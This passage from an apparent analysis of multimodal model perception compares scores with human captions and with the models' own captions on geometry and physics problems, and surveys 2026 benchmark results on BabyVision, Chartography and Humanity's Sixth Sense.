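The four open models did better with human captions but not with their own, as one would expect if they misread the diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with its own captions than with human ones, so misreading was probably not its main problem here. Nearly all the benefit of human captions came from Geometry3K, a set of school-level problems, where the average rose from 46.9% to 73.2%. The average on olympiad problems went from 32.1% to 32.4%.

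In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.0% with the image, 55.9% with its own captions and 62.1% with a human caption. About two-thirds of the gain therefore required no outside information about the picture. The other models' scores changed by at most about 4 points, so they either already read the diagrams well enough or could not solve the problems even with a caption.

The study also reports recovery rates, the share of failed problems that a model solved after receiving the human caption. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 54% of its failures in geometry, but this may not mean that misreading caused over half of them. Those recoveries alone would have added about 19 points to its score, which rose by only 2. The model must have lost roughly 17 points on problems it had solved with the image, so many of the recoveries may have been chance variation.

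Human captions may have both corrected perception and supplied part of the reasoning, if they covered the governing principles. The models' captions had to cover those principles as well as the scene and its quantities.

A correct caption for a BlindTest image would answer the question by itself, for example by stating the gap between two circles. Dan's tests of touching solids came close to using such captions by supplying coordinates instead of the image. High scores on such a test show that a model understands the question, but not whether the encoder or the language model causes its errors on images, because the text replaces the visual tokens.

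### Scores of current models

No BlindTest scores turned up for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026, though some may exist. Results on other tests are not a reliable substitute, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had very similar scores on MMMU but very different scores on BabyVision.

Scores on BabyVision have risen quickly since January. In August 2026, Qwen reported 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for others to download and run, and 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size. On RealWorldQA, which uses photographs of everyday scenes, the newer model gained less than 2 points. It may have become better at perceiving puzzles without becoming much better at perceiving photographs, or its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles. Such training is possible, since Chen and colleagues collected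 1,400 training examples themselves. Qwen's figures are self-reported. They also include a BabyVision score of 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, so progress has been uneven across models.

Qwen3.8-27B reached 85.6% with a code interpreter, which let it write and run programs while answering, but that score also reflects its skill with tools.

Recent results for the three newest models come from broader tests. One is Chartography, which uses specialised charts such as survival curves and flow diagrams. The page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists Chartography scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test requires perception, knowledge of the field and several steps of reasoning, so an error could come from any of them.

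*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about things that an image or video only implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. People scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so the text alone helped far less than it did on MMMU. But the researchers rejected every question whose answer became obvious in an enlarged crop. That rule excludes much of what BlindTest measures, such as whether there is a gap between two circles.
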